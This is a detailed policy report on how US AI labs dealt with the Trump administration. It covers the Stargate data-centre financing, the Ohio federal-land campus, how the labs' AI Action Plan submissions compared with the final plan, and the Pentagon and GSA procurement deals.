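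Stargate has been slower to build than its competitors. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that one rival data centre passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when Stargate had about a fifth of that. It attributes this partly to the decision to build gas plants on site. An empty data-centre building with its power connections normally costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt, but Crusoe's chief executive put his company's at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants.

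Musk's claim that there was no money now looks too strong, since about $31 billion has been spent on Abilene. But the partners said they would "immediately" begin deploying the first $100 billion, and after 21 months only one campus is finished.

### Ohio brings the government in

The federal government is much more involved in the Pike County campus. Part of the campus is on the grounds of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. The Energy Department listed Portsmouth in 2025 among 16 federal sites where it could invite companies to build data centres, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In March 2026 the department announced a partnership there with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio. OpenAI joined in August, with a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity.

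The costs and risks fall on a surprising number of parties.

- The Energy Department leases federal land to an affiliate of SB Energy, which in return pays to speed up the clean-up of the old plant.
- Japan provides $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power, as part of its trade agreement with Trump, according to U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).
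- SB Energy builds, owns and runs the data centre, and pays for $4.2 billion of transmission lines.
- Nvidia invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy and gives credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts.
- OpenAI pays rent, but only as each part of the campus is ready for use.
- Pike County would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for payments of up to $1.5 billion. These are terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment on 18 November, before any final agreement.

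OpenAI's project did get a backstop after all, from its chip supplier, Nvidia. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant appears, up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold for less than its value, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Nvidia has a good reason to take that risk, because the campus will use only its hardware. But Nvidia is guaranteeing the site where its customer will use its chips, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt both companies at once.

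The federal government also helped the campus with permits. In June 2026 the campus became the first AI data centre in FAST-41, a federal programme that sets a public timetable for all of a project's environmental reviews and approvals, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The programme coordinates the reviews but does not waive them.

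In return, Trump called technology companies to the White House in March 2026 and pressed them to pledge to supply their own power, so that households would not pay for data centres through their electricity bills. SB Energy's promise to pay for the transmission lines follows from that pledge. Whether residents will be protected depends on a project that does not yet exist. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, but analysts interviewed for *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more potential problems than benefits in the gas plant.

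### Who proposed it, and who paid?

The companies proposed the Stargate project announced in January 2025 and undertook to pay for it. They had the site, the name and a commercial need for computing power before Trump took office. State direction is a poor explanation, because no official made them do anything they had not already planned. Corporate capture is not much better as an explanation of the launch, because the president changed no rule and spent no public money at that point. Shared interest explains most of it, since Trump wanted a large investment to announce and the companies wanted to build. Both sides also got some free publicity.

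The dispute over the backstop is better evidence, since OpenAI and the White House appeared to want different things. OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal guarantee, Sacks publicly rejected a bailout, and the company disowned the idea within about a day. If OpenAI had captured the administration's policy, it would probably have done better. But it lost little by retreating, since it kept the benefit of the July order and later obtained a place on federal land.

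The Ohio campus looks most like a bargain between the government and a private developer. The Energy Department had already offered the land before OpenAI got involved, and the administration steered $33.3 billion from outside the federal budget towards the power supply. In exchange, it got the developer to pay for transmission lines and for cleaning up a nuclear site. The public still bears some of the cost, because the campus uses federal land and, if Pike County's terms stand, its owners will not pay full local taxes. The administration calls the campus a "public-private partnership", which is fair, though the term would have been wrong for the project Trump announced in the Roosevelt Room.

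## What did the labs ask of the AI Action Plan, and what did they get?

In March 2025 the labs told the White House what they wanted in its AI Action Plan, which came out on 23 July. They did well on faster permits, open models and federal use of AI. They got a weaker measure on state AI laws than they had asked for, and the plan does not mention copyright. The labs had made opposing requests on chip exports, so the plan could not have satisfied all of them.

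### The submissions

Published counts of the comments range from 8,755 to more than 10,000. Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments* (2025), which appeared six days after the deadline, gives the lower figure. The federal office that collected the comments eventually posted 10,068, excluding duplicates and off-topic replies, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*. Officials probably had not finished logging submissions when they gave the first figure.

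OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) filled the 15 pages that the rules allowed. It opened by proposing that AI companies voluntarily give the Commerce Department knowledge of their models and access to them in exchange for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Companies that took part would also get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. In a footnote, Lehane conceded that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, which meant the White House could support that request but not grant it by itself.

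OpenAI also wanted changes to Biden's diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to American chips. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but moving many more countries into the first, and abolishing the caps on how much computing power a country could buy. China would have stayed in the third tier, under strict controls. On copyright, OpenAI wanted the government to defend the view that training a model is "fair use", which American law permits without the copyright owner's permission. It also asked for tax credits, loans, guarantees and government commitments to buy computing power. Lehane presented these as ideas the administration had already proposed, so it is hard to say who thought of them first.

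Anthropic (2025) expected AI systems that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, so it wanted the government to be able to tell what such systems could do. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and to have federal scientists develop national-security tests with the labs. If the tests turned up evidence of critical risks, Anthropic thought the law should require developers to test their models. It warned that R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious.

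Anthropic, in contrast to OpenAI, wanted tighter export controls on chips. It asked the administration to restrict the H20, a chip made for sale to China that existing controls did not cover. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips, worth some $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit because it feared smuggling. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, based on an estimate that training a single frontier model would by then take about five gigawatts. Its submission contains no requests on copyright or preemption of state laws.

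Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for federal law to displace state laws on frontier models, and for copyright rules that let developers train on publicly available material. Google would accept Commerce Department tests of models for national-security risks if they were voluntary. It also proposed that other countries accept tests by a developer's home government, so that a company would be tested only once. Some of its requests, such as reviewing patents granted in error and making it easier to hire foreign experts, concerned problems the smaller labs hardly mentioned.

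Meta wrote mostly about open models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, and warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. It also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Dinesh reports in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* that Microsoft complained that conflicting rules diverted companies' spending from innovation to compliance. It preferred voluntary, industry-led standards.

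The companies all adapted their arguments to the Trump administration. Platformer, which discloses that its author's boyfriend works at Anthropic, noted that the company had presented its usual concerns about AI risk as national security concerns. OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to argue for policies they already wanted.

### What the White House published

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, signed its introduction. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the document has 28 pages and more than 90 recommended actions, and its main drafter was Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office. Ball had earlier suggested that labs volunteer for outside oversight in return for protection from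 lawsuits, which is similar to what OpenAI offered. The All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, helped host the launch.

Trump signed three executive orders the same day. One was meant to speed up permits for data centres, another to promote exports of American AI, and the third to keep what he called "woke AI" out of federal purchases.

The plan is a list of recommendations to agencies. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* points out that the plan is not an executive order. The recommendations vary widely in strength. The White House wanted to "mandate" access to language models for federal employees who could use them, but only to "explore the need" for a new water permit. A lab's request could therefore appear in the plan and still be far from granted.

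The table compares the labs' main requests with the text of the three pillars in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies. "Altered" means the White House addressed the subject but recommended something different or weaker.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt data centres from lengthy environmental review | OpenAI | Adopted | New exemptions for work that normally has no significant effect |
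| A nationwide water permit for data centres | Meta | Altered | A recommendation to explore one, with generous terms if adopted |
| Federal land for power plants and data centres | Anthropic | Adopted | Agencies should identify suitable sites |
| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Anthropic | Altered | Measures to expand the grid, with no target |
| Federal guarantees, loans and tax credits for data centres | OpenAI | Ignored | Nothing, though Trump's permitting order of the same day covers financial support |
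| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Altered | Less federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws |
| Support for open models, and no export controls on them | Meta | Adopted | A "supportive environment" and no new restrictions |
| Keep a federal centre for testing models | Anthropic; OpenAI and Google wanted similar work | Adopted | A long list of tasks for the renamed centre, CAISI |
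| Mandatory testing if evidence of critical risks appears | Anthropic | Ignored | Testing in partnership with developers |
| Much wider use of AI by federal employees | Anthropic, OpenAI | Adopted | Access for all employees whose work could benefit |
| Faster security approval of AI products for agencies | OpenAI, Google | Altered | A shared purchasing system, but no change to the approval process |
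| Protection for training on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Ignored | Nothing |
| A looser version of the three-tier chip rule | OpenAI | Altered | Exports to willing allies, with no mention of tiers |
| Controls on the H20 chip | Anthropic | Ignored | Nothing on particular chips |
| Stronger enforcement of chip controls | Anthropic, Google | Adopted | More monitoring, and possibly chips that can confirm their location |
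| Better data on AI's effect on jobs | Anthropic | Altered | New analysis of data that agencies already collect |

No outcome in the table is "rejected" because the White House did not openly refuse any of these requests. Where it disagreed with a request, or could not agree internally, it seems to have left the subject out of the plan. An omission is therefore weak evidence of what officials thought. The administration also handled some subjects separately, including the H20 chip, which it addressed through decisions on chip sales.

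### Permits

Every lab whose submission is known wanted faster permits, and the White House recommended several ways to speed them up. The National Environmental Policy Act normally requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A "categorical exclusion" exempts a class of actions that the agency has decided rarely do significant harm. OpenAI had suggested categorical exclusions by name in March, and they are the plan's first recommendation on permits.

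The water permit is a more telling match because it is specific. Under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a developer needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill in wetlands or streams. Applying for an individual permit can add a couple of years to a project, as the journalist Molly Taft explained in PBS's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations*. A nationwide permit gives blanket approval to a type of work. Taft said that Meta had specifically asked for one to cover data centres, as had the Data Center Coalition, a lobbying group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

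In the plan, the White House recommended exploring the idea and added two terms that would make such a permit more valuable. Developers would not have to notify the Corps before building, and the permit would cover sites as large as a modern AI data centre. It is hard to imagine officials arriving at this independently while thinking about how to beat China, because it is the sort of detail a company's lawyers know about.

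The Corps had already proposed on 18 June, before the plan came out, to reissue and modify its nationwide permits (Schiff, 2025). Meta had made its submission three months earlier, so the timing is consistent with the industry having had the idea first. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, objected in a letter to the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency that the administration was loosening environmental rules just as data centres were multiplying.

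Anthropic asked the government to consider using federal land. In separate infrastructure proposals, it gave as a reason that developers leasing land from the Defense or Energy Department could avoid state and local zoning, which people living near such sites might not like. The White House also included federal land in the plan, and the Ohio campus that OpenAI joined in 2026 is an example of what could result.

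The labs got less of what they wanted on power lines. OpenAI wanted a law on electricity transmission as ambitious as the one that created the interstate highways. The White House wrote at some length about the grid but gave no express direction to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agency responsible for transmission, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*. The White House could tell its own agencies to approve buildings faster, but states, utilities and independent regulators control much of what delays a power line.

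### Half of OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI offered the government access to its models in exchange for protection from state laws. The White House was enthusiastic about the access but gave only weak support to the protection.

Between March and July the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its survival had been in some doubt, and Platformer wrote in March that the administration was gutting it. Yet CAISI appears in more than a dozen of the plan's recommendations. The White House wanted it to work with developers to test frontier models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also wanted CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and hidden weaknesses, help agencies run their own tests, and work with the labs to protect their secrets from spies.

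Anthropic got most of what it had wanted from the institute, though the institute's name no longer includes "safety". OpenAI suggested that the government look for "back doors or malign influence" in foreign models. Under the plan, CAISI would examine adversaries' systems for "backdoors" and "malign foreign influence". The plan's wording may have come from OpenAI, or it may just be common in Washington writing about foreign technology.

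The plan gave CAISI no power to test a model without the lab's consent, proposed no law to change that, and promised CAISI no budget. Google, which wanted testing to stay voluntary, got more of what it wanted on this point than Anthropic did. OpenAI's position was more awkward, because the White House asked for the partnership without promising the protection OpenAI wanted in return. OpenAI would probably have cooperated anyway, because testing by a friendly government helps a company sell to cautious customers.

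On state laws, the White House recommended that agencies that award AI funding consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and give less to states whose rules might make the funding less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. But it said the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, though it did not define "prudent".

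Under the plan, a state could keep its law if it was willing to risk losing some federal money, and a lab operating there would still have to obey it. A large state might well accept that risk, so Dinesh's claim that the plan "functionally" enacts federal preemption is too strong.

The White House largely agreed with OpenAI and Google on preemption. The obstacle was Congress, where the Senate had just dropped a ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. We therefore can't infer much about the labs' influence over the White House from their failure to get preemption.

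### Open models

In the plan, the White House said open models, whose weights anyone can download, are valuable to start-ups, academic researchers and businesses with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also wanted open models to spread American values abroad. It left the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer".

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the plan "incredibly important" for American innovation and national security, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Dinesh concludes that Meta probably heavily influenced the part of the plan on open models, since no other leading AI company discussed them.

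OpenAI had called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said America needed both. It wanted open models to be readily available to developers in partner countries. Organisations outside the frontier labs supported open models more strongly. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute, put open innovation first among its four priorities, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for others, made the same case in *AI Policy @🤗* (2025). The White House could have drawn its arguments about academic research from any of them.

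Meta's main fear was that the government would restrict exports of open models. The government was not doing so, and even Biden's diffusion rule had covered only the weights of closed models, so Meta's request was easy to grant. The plan's praise for open models was still useful to Meta, because an administration so worried about China might have been expected to dislike making American technology freely available worldwide.

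### Copyright

Copyright was the labs' clearest failure in the plan. OpenAI had warned that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American ones had no right to fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google and Meta had made similar requests. More than 400 people in the film industry, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission asking Trump not to weaken copyright for AI companies' benefit. They argued that the companies could negotiate licences, as every other industry does.

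The White House sided with neither in writing. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) says the plan does not discuss copyright or training data. The plan's closest measures would make government data easier to use, which OpenAI had also requested. They mostly concern scientific data, which would not replace the books and news articles that language models learn to write from.

At the launch, however, Trump sided with the labs. He said nobody could expect a successful AI programme if companies had to pay for every article or book a model had learned from. He compared training to a person learning from a book, and said that China was not paying.

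Trump's remarks did not change the law. Courts decide whether a particular use is fair, and authors and publishers were already suing AI companies over training. Meta had asked Trump to settle the matter by executive order, but a president cannot decide those cases. His administration could have done something smaller that OpenAI had proposed, and weighed in on the litigation where it thought important principles were at risk. Leaving copyright out of the plan let Trump side with the technology companies in a speech without committing his officials to a fight with publishers and film studios.

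### Chips and federal purchasing

Anthropic wanted tighter chip export controls, while OpenAI and Google wanted looser ones for most countries. The White House gave something to each. It recommended closer monitoring of countries where smugglers might divert chips to China, and asked officials to explore features that would let a chip confirm its location. It also proposed new controls on components used in chip-making machines. But it also wanted the Commerce Department to help companies export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications.

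The export programme resembles OpenAI's proposal to build a large bloc of countries that use American technology. But OpenAI had wanted countries to commit to democratic principles for AI before they joined the top tier. The White House offered the technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", which could include undemocratic governments.

Google and OpenAI had themselves proposed stronger enforcement, although Dinesh treats the tougher enforcement measures as a defeat for them and Meta, and as a sign that national security limits the industry's influence. Google had asked for a better-funded export-control agency and more work against smuggling, and OpenAI had suggested developing hardware that would make chips harder to divert. They objected instead to restrictions on selling to friendly countries. The three-tier rule they wanted to change was no longer much of a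 threat by July, because the Commerce Department had announced in May that it would not enforce it.

The labs wanted the government to buy more AI, and the White House was already inclined to do so. Anthropic had asked for AI tools for every federal job that involves processing text, images, audio or video. In the plan, the White House recommended giving all employees whose work could benefit from frontier models access to them and training. It also wanted a shared system that would let any agency choose among several models, which suited the labs better than a contract with a single winner.

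OpenAI complained mainly about FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies to use. The company wrote that approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the commercial world. The plan does not mention FedRAMP.

The White House also attached conditions that none of these submissions had requested. The government would buy frontier models only from developers who ensured that their systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan also recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud providers to get priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Such an agreement could oblige a company to serve the department before its paying customers, so it is a better example of state direction than most of the plan. Companies could presumably negotiate terms, since the plan recommends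 agreements rather than orders.

### Did the submissions shape the plan?

The paper that most directly tries to answer this question is by Dinesh, then a student at Georgetown University. It draws on 36 comments that AI companies sent to federal agencies on various subjects over several years, but its case study of the Action Plan uses only seven, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. Dinesh compared the companies' requests with the final text and concluded that they had successfully advocated for several provisions.

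The comparison is useful, and Dinesh was right to draw attention to the water permit, but the inference from it is much weaker. Dinesh argues that the similarities should not be attributed to coincidence, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider all relevant comments that arrive on time. That duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule. The Action Plan is not a rule, so the White House could legally have ignored every submission.

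Even where the duty applies, an agency can consider a comment and then not act on it. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments mainly to show a court that they have read them. The evidence is mixed, however, as Tran and colleagues also cite research that finds businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters do.

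Dinesh's study also lacks a comparison group. If the White House had adopted as many requests from universities, unions and local governments, the overlap with the companies' requests would not show special influence. Stanford HAI's submission suggests that the plan matched at least some requests from outside the companies. A researcher could test this by drawing a sample from all 10,068 comments, hiding the names, and scoring how often the plan matched each group's requests. This would show whether the plan matched the companies' requests more often than other groups', but not whether the companies influenced it, because officials may have already held the same views.

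Tran and colleagues worked on a much larger scale but asked a different question. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related federal proposals and requests for information, then removed short, duplicate and otherwise unsuitable ones, which left 2,664. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, checked the model's accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared groups, controlling for comment length.

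Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. In comments of the same length, government bodies, civil-society groups, trade associations and universities included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. The gap was widest for research, where universities cited about eight times as many articles as businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited far more legal and government sources than the companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that this may be a division of labour, with the firms making assertions and their associations supplying the legal argument.

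Five of the seven footnotes in Anthropic's submission cite work by Anthropic or its chief executive, which left officials dependent on the company for the facts. Anthropic's reliance on its own work is not necessarily a fault, since few outsiders could have known how its latest model performed on questions about biological weapons.

These results count against the theory that companies influence officials by overwhelming them with more technical evidence than anyone else can supply. But Tran and colleagues measured only what commenters cited, not how the government responded, so the results don't show that companies lacked influence. Officials may have listened to OpenAI because it made ChatGPT, regardless of what it cited, and the labs could also make their case in meetings that leave no public record.

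The comments also varied widely in length and detail. Tran and colleagues set aside 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. If their collection includes the comments on the Action Plan, as seems likely, most of those must have been that short. Someone drafting a plan in a few months would have found more to use in Google's 12 detailed pages than in a paragraph from a worried citizen, which gives well-staffed companies an advantage even if officials treat everyone fairly.

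The water permit and some other technical details likely came from the industry, though this is unproven. Industry influence isn't needed to explain the broad aims, because Trump had promised energy and less regulation before the labs wrote their submissions. The labs had also already heard JD Vance's speech in Paris, and OpenAI quoted him in its first paragraph. Matching texts alone do not meet Daniel Carpenter's standard for capture, which also requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest.

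### What the government had done by late 2026

The White House could act quickly where it only had to instruct agencies. Its permitting order of 23 July, issued the same day as the plan, turned many of the plan's environmental recommendations into instructions. The plan also recommended using the FAST-41 programme for more data centres, and the Ohio campus entered that programme in June 2026.

The water permit took longer. The Army Corps of Engineers authorised its nationwide permits for another five years in December 2025, but data-centre lobbyists evidently had not got everything they wanted. *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* (Willson, 2026) reports that they were still urging the administration to expand the use of such permits in May 2026.

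The labs kept negotiating with the administration after the plan came out. The White House science office carried out the plan's first recommendation by asking for comments on federal rules that hold back AI. In its October reply, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan and the Energy Department's move a week earlier to streamline state-by-state processes that were delaying energy projects. It then asked for tax credits and loan guarantees, a request that drew criticism in November.

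CAISI began its part of the work that autumn by publishing an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The evaluation also compared how often DeepSeek's and American models repeated Chinese government narratives, as the White House had asked. In December 2025, Trump went beyond the plan on state laws with an executive order that included the threat to withhold funds.

Progress on the rest is harder to follow. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) held a hearing on the plan that January and asked how the science office was coordinating the agencies responsible for carrying it out, and what Congress could do to help.

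Copyright remained unresolved for the labs. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still complaining that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones in training data. He asked for policy to reduce such barriers while promoting a new series of open models.

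## What did the labs give and get as government suppliers?

The labs made very little money from sales to the federal government in 2025. Four of them won Pentagon agreements nominally worth $200 million each, but by the following spring the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under its agreement with OpenAI. Civilian agencies paid each lab a dollar or less for a year or more of access. In return the labs got users, a customer they could cite to other buyers, and a way into a very large market. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to charge by usage. The government also attached a political condition to the models it bought.

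### OpenAI for Government

On 16 June 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing federal work under one name (OpenAI, 2025). That work included projects with NASA, the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the national laboratories, and a product called ChatGPT Gov. OpenAI offered federal, state and local agencies its most capable models in secure environments, hands-on support, and advance notice of what it was developing. A few customers could also get custom models for national security.

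Much of this was repackaging. The new part was a pilot programme with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), under a contract worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon and OpenAI described the work differently. The Pentagon's announcement mentions prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", as reproduced in *HQ08832590012*, the record of the award in HigherGov, a commercial database. OpenAI's examples were nearly all office work, such as helping service members get health care and analysing data on military purchases, though it also mentioned cyber defence. It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. An OpenAI official said in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* that these policies ruled out developing or using weapons.

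A model can help with warfighting without operating a weapon, for example by summarising intelligence reports. Somebody would have to decide where such help ends and the use of a weapon begins, but neither announcement specified who.

### The July awards

On 14 July, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same ceiling as OpenAI's award. According to *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. The office named only broad areas of use, including warfighting, intelligence and ordinary business systems. Meta, the fifth frontier lab, received no award.

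xAI used the occasion to launch a government version of Grok. It also announced that it had joined the General Services Administration's (GSA's) schedule, a list of approved suppliers from which any agency can buy, as Fortune (2025) reported. The timing was remarkable. Elon Musk had quarrelled publicly with Trump in June, and less than a week before the award Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. Neither stopped xAI from getting the same ceiling as its rivals, which suggests that the Pentagon cared most about having several suppliers.

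The awards were also useful to CDAO, because managing a well-known contract could help the office survive. Breaking Defense reported that it had important vacancies after the change of president, and that there were rumours the Pentagon might cut it or merge it with another unit.

OpenAI's award was an "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Congress allows the Pentagon to use these agreements for prototypes, partly to attract companies that find the normal process too slow. The two sides can negotiate terms such as intellectual property rights instead of accepting standard clauses. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often award the company a production contract without a new competition, so even a small first agreement can be valuable.

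In a thesis on what attracts AI firms to military work, Bowne concluded that they prefer flexible, negotiated contracts that are awarded quickly, and recommended that the Pentagon use more other transaction agreements. The flexibility of these agreements makes it easier for a lab to include its own usage policy, and lets the Pentagon start with a small payment and decide later whether to spend more.

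### What was the $200 million worth?

When OpenAI received its award, the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, only $1,999,998, about 1% of the $200 million ceiling. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* gives the sum as $1.9 million.

Breaking Defense was fairly optimistic that the rest of the money would follow quickly, because OpenAI was due to finish its work by July 2026. Many big Pentagon technology contracts instead spread their headline value over as much as a decade and guarantee only a small part of it.

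Nine months into the best-known AI contract of 2025, the Pentagon had still committed only $2.0 million to OpenAI, according to HigherGov's record, last modified on 31 March 2026. The contract's end date had moved to June 2027, but the record lists its potential value as $1,999,999, one dollar more than the original commitment. The Pentagon may have paid OpenAI under other agreements, so these figures may not cover everything the company earned from the military.

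Even the full ceiling would have been small for OpenAI. In June 2025 the company claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion, a figure that projects current sales over a whole year. The calculation is simple:

- The ceiling was 2% of that revenue ($200 million divided by $10 billion).
- The sum actually committed was 0.02% ($2 million divided by $10 billion).

Press reports later put OpenAI's full-year 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, which would lower the first figure to about 1.5%. Both percentages also overstate the contract's size relative to revenue, because they compare more than a year of possible payments with one year of revenue.

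OpenAI had raised $40 billion from investors in March, 200 times the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon award. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reports that all four awards would total $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option. Even that total would be less than a thousandth of the Pentagon's roughly $1 trillion annual budget.

OpenAI could therefore have lost the contract without much harm to its finances. Any power the government had over the lab in 2025 came from other sources, such as permits, export policy, or the damage a public quarrel with Washington might do to OpenAI's other business. The Pentagon did not depend on OpenAI either, since it had three other suppliers on similar terms.

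### A dollar per agency

GSA made the offers to civilian agencies through a programme called OneGov, starting with OpenAI's on 6 August 2025. GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations, for $1 for a year. The price had been $191 per user, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

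GSA publicly encouraged other American companies to follow OpenAI's lead, and three did within two months. GSA (2025) announced an offer from Anthropic to all three branches of government on 12 August, and GSA (2025) announced an offer from Google nine days later. In September GSA added xAI, whose offer had the lowest price and the longest term.

| Lab | Price per agency | What the agency got |
|---|---|---|
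| OpenAI | $1 | ChatGPT Enterprise for a year, training, and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models |
| Anthropic | $1 | Claude until August 2026, limited to the basic Haiku and Sonnet models |
| Google | $0.47 | Gemini and other AI and cloud tools, into 2026 |
| xAI | $0.42 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 18 months, with xAI engineers to help install them |

Google presumably chose 47 cents as a compliment to the 47th president. The price differences didn't matter, since even the largest department could afford any of these offers. GSA also made Meta's Llama models available to agencies, but Meta offered no discount because anyone could already download the models for free.

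GSA got these terms mainly because the labs were competing with each other, so it did not have to threaten anybody. Once OpenAI had offered its product for almost nothing, a rival that charged the normal price would have had trouble finding federal users.

The offers resembled free trials. xAI's agreement included an "upgrade path" to paid subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. Anthropic's $1 offer left out Opus, its most capable family of models at the time, according to terms published by its reseller, Carahsoft. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) presented the company's offer as a contribution to the administration's goals. The offer did contribute to them, but it also introduced ChatGPT to a workforce of millions.

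ProPublica had reported on a similar case under Biden, when Microsoft gave federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited period. Once an agency had installed them, switching to a competitor would have been expensive and awkward, so it had little choice but to pay when the trial ended. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft said its only aim had been to meet an urgent government request to improve security.

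Chatbots are probably easier to replace than security software, because employees can type the same question into another one. Switching becomes harder once an agency has built a model into its own programs or trained thousands of people to use one company's tools, so the agency can bargain best before then. Under the 2025 offers, agencies put off most of the bargaining until after they had come to depend on the products.

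### GenAI.mil and the Genesis Mission

The government began two larger programmes at the end of 2025. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and the Pentagon later added products from xAI and OpenAI. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that the site had almost 1.7 million users, more than half of the roughly three million people the Pentagon had hoped to reach.

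GenAI.mil put a finished product in front of nearly everyone in the military, much as the $1 offers did in civilian agencies. The July 2025 awards had paid only for prototypes that a few offices would test. For Google, being the first lab on the site probably mattered more than the $200 million ceiling on its July award. But the Pentagon owns the site and can add or remove models, so it depends less on any one lab than an agency whose staff use only ChatGPT.

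Trump created the Genesis Mission, a scientific research programme, by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department is to build a platform that combines its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to help researchers plan experiments and test hypotheses. Trump compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

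In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations that wanted to take part, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The agreements were statements of intent rather than large purchases. OpenAI was already deploying models at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons as well as basic science.

Through Genesis, the AI labs can gain expertise and data that are harder to buy elsewhere. The national laboratories have scientists who can tell whether a model's answer about materials or nuclear physics is right, and decades of experimental data that are not on the internet. In return, the government gets to use models it could not build itself. This looks more like an exchange than the Pentagon awards do, because each side has something the other lacks.

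### The order against "woke AI"

The administration also wanted to influence how the models behaved. On 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It required agencies to buy only large language models that followed two "unbiased AI principles".

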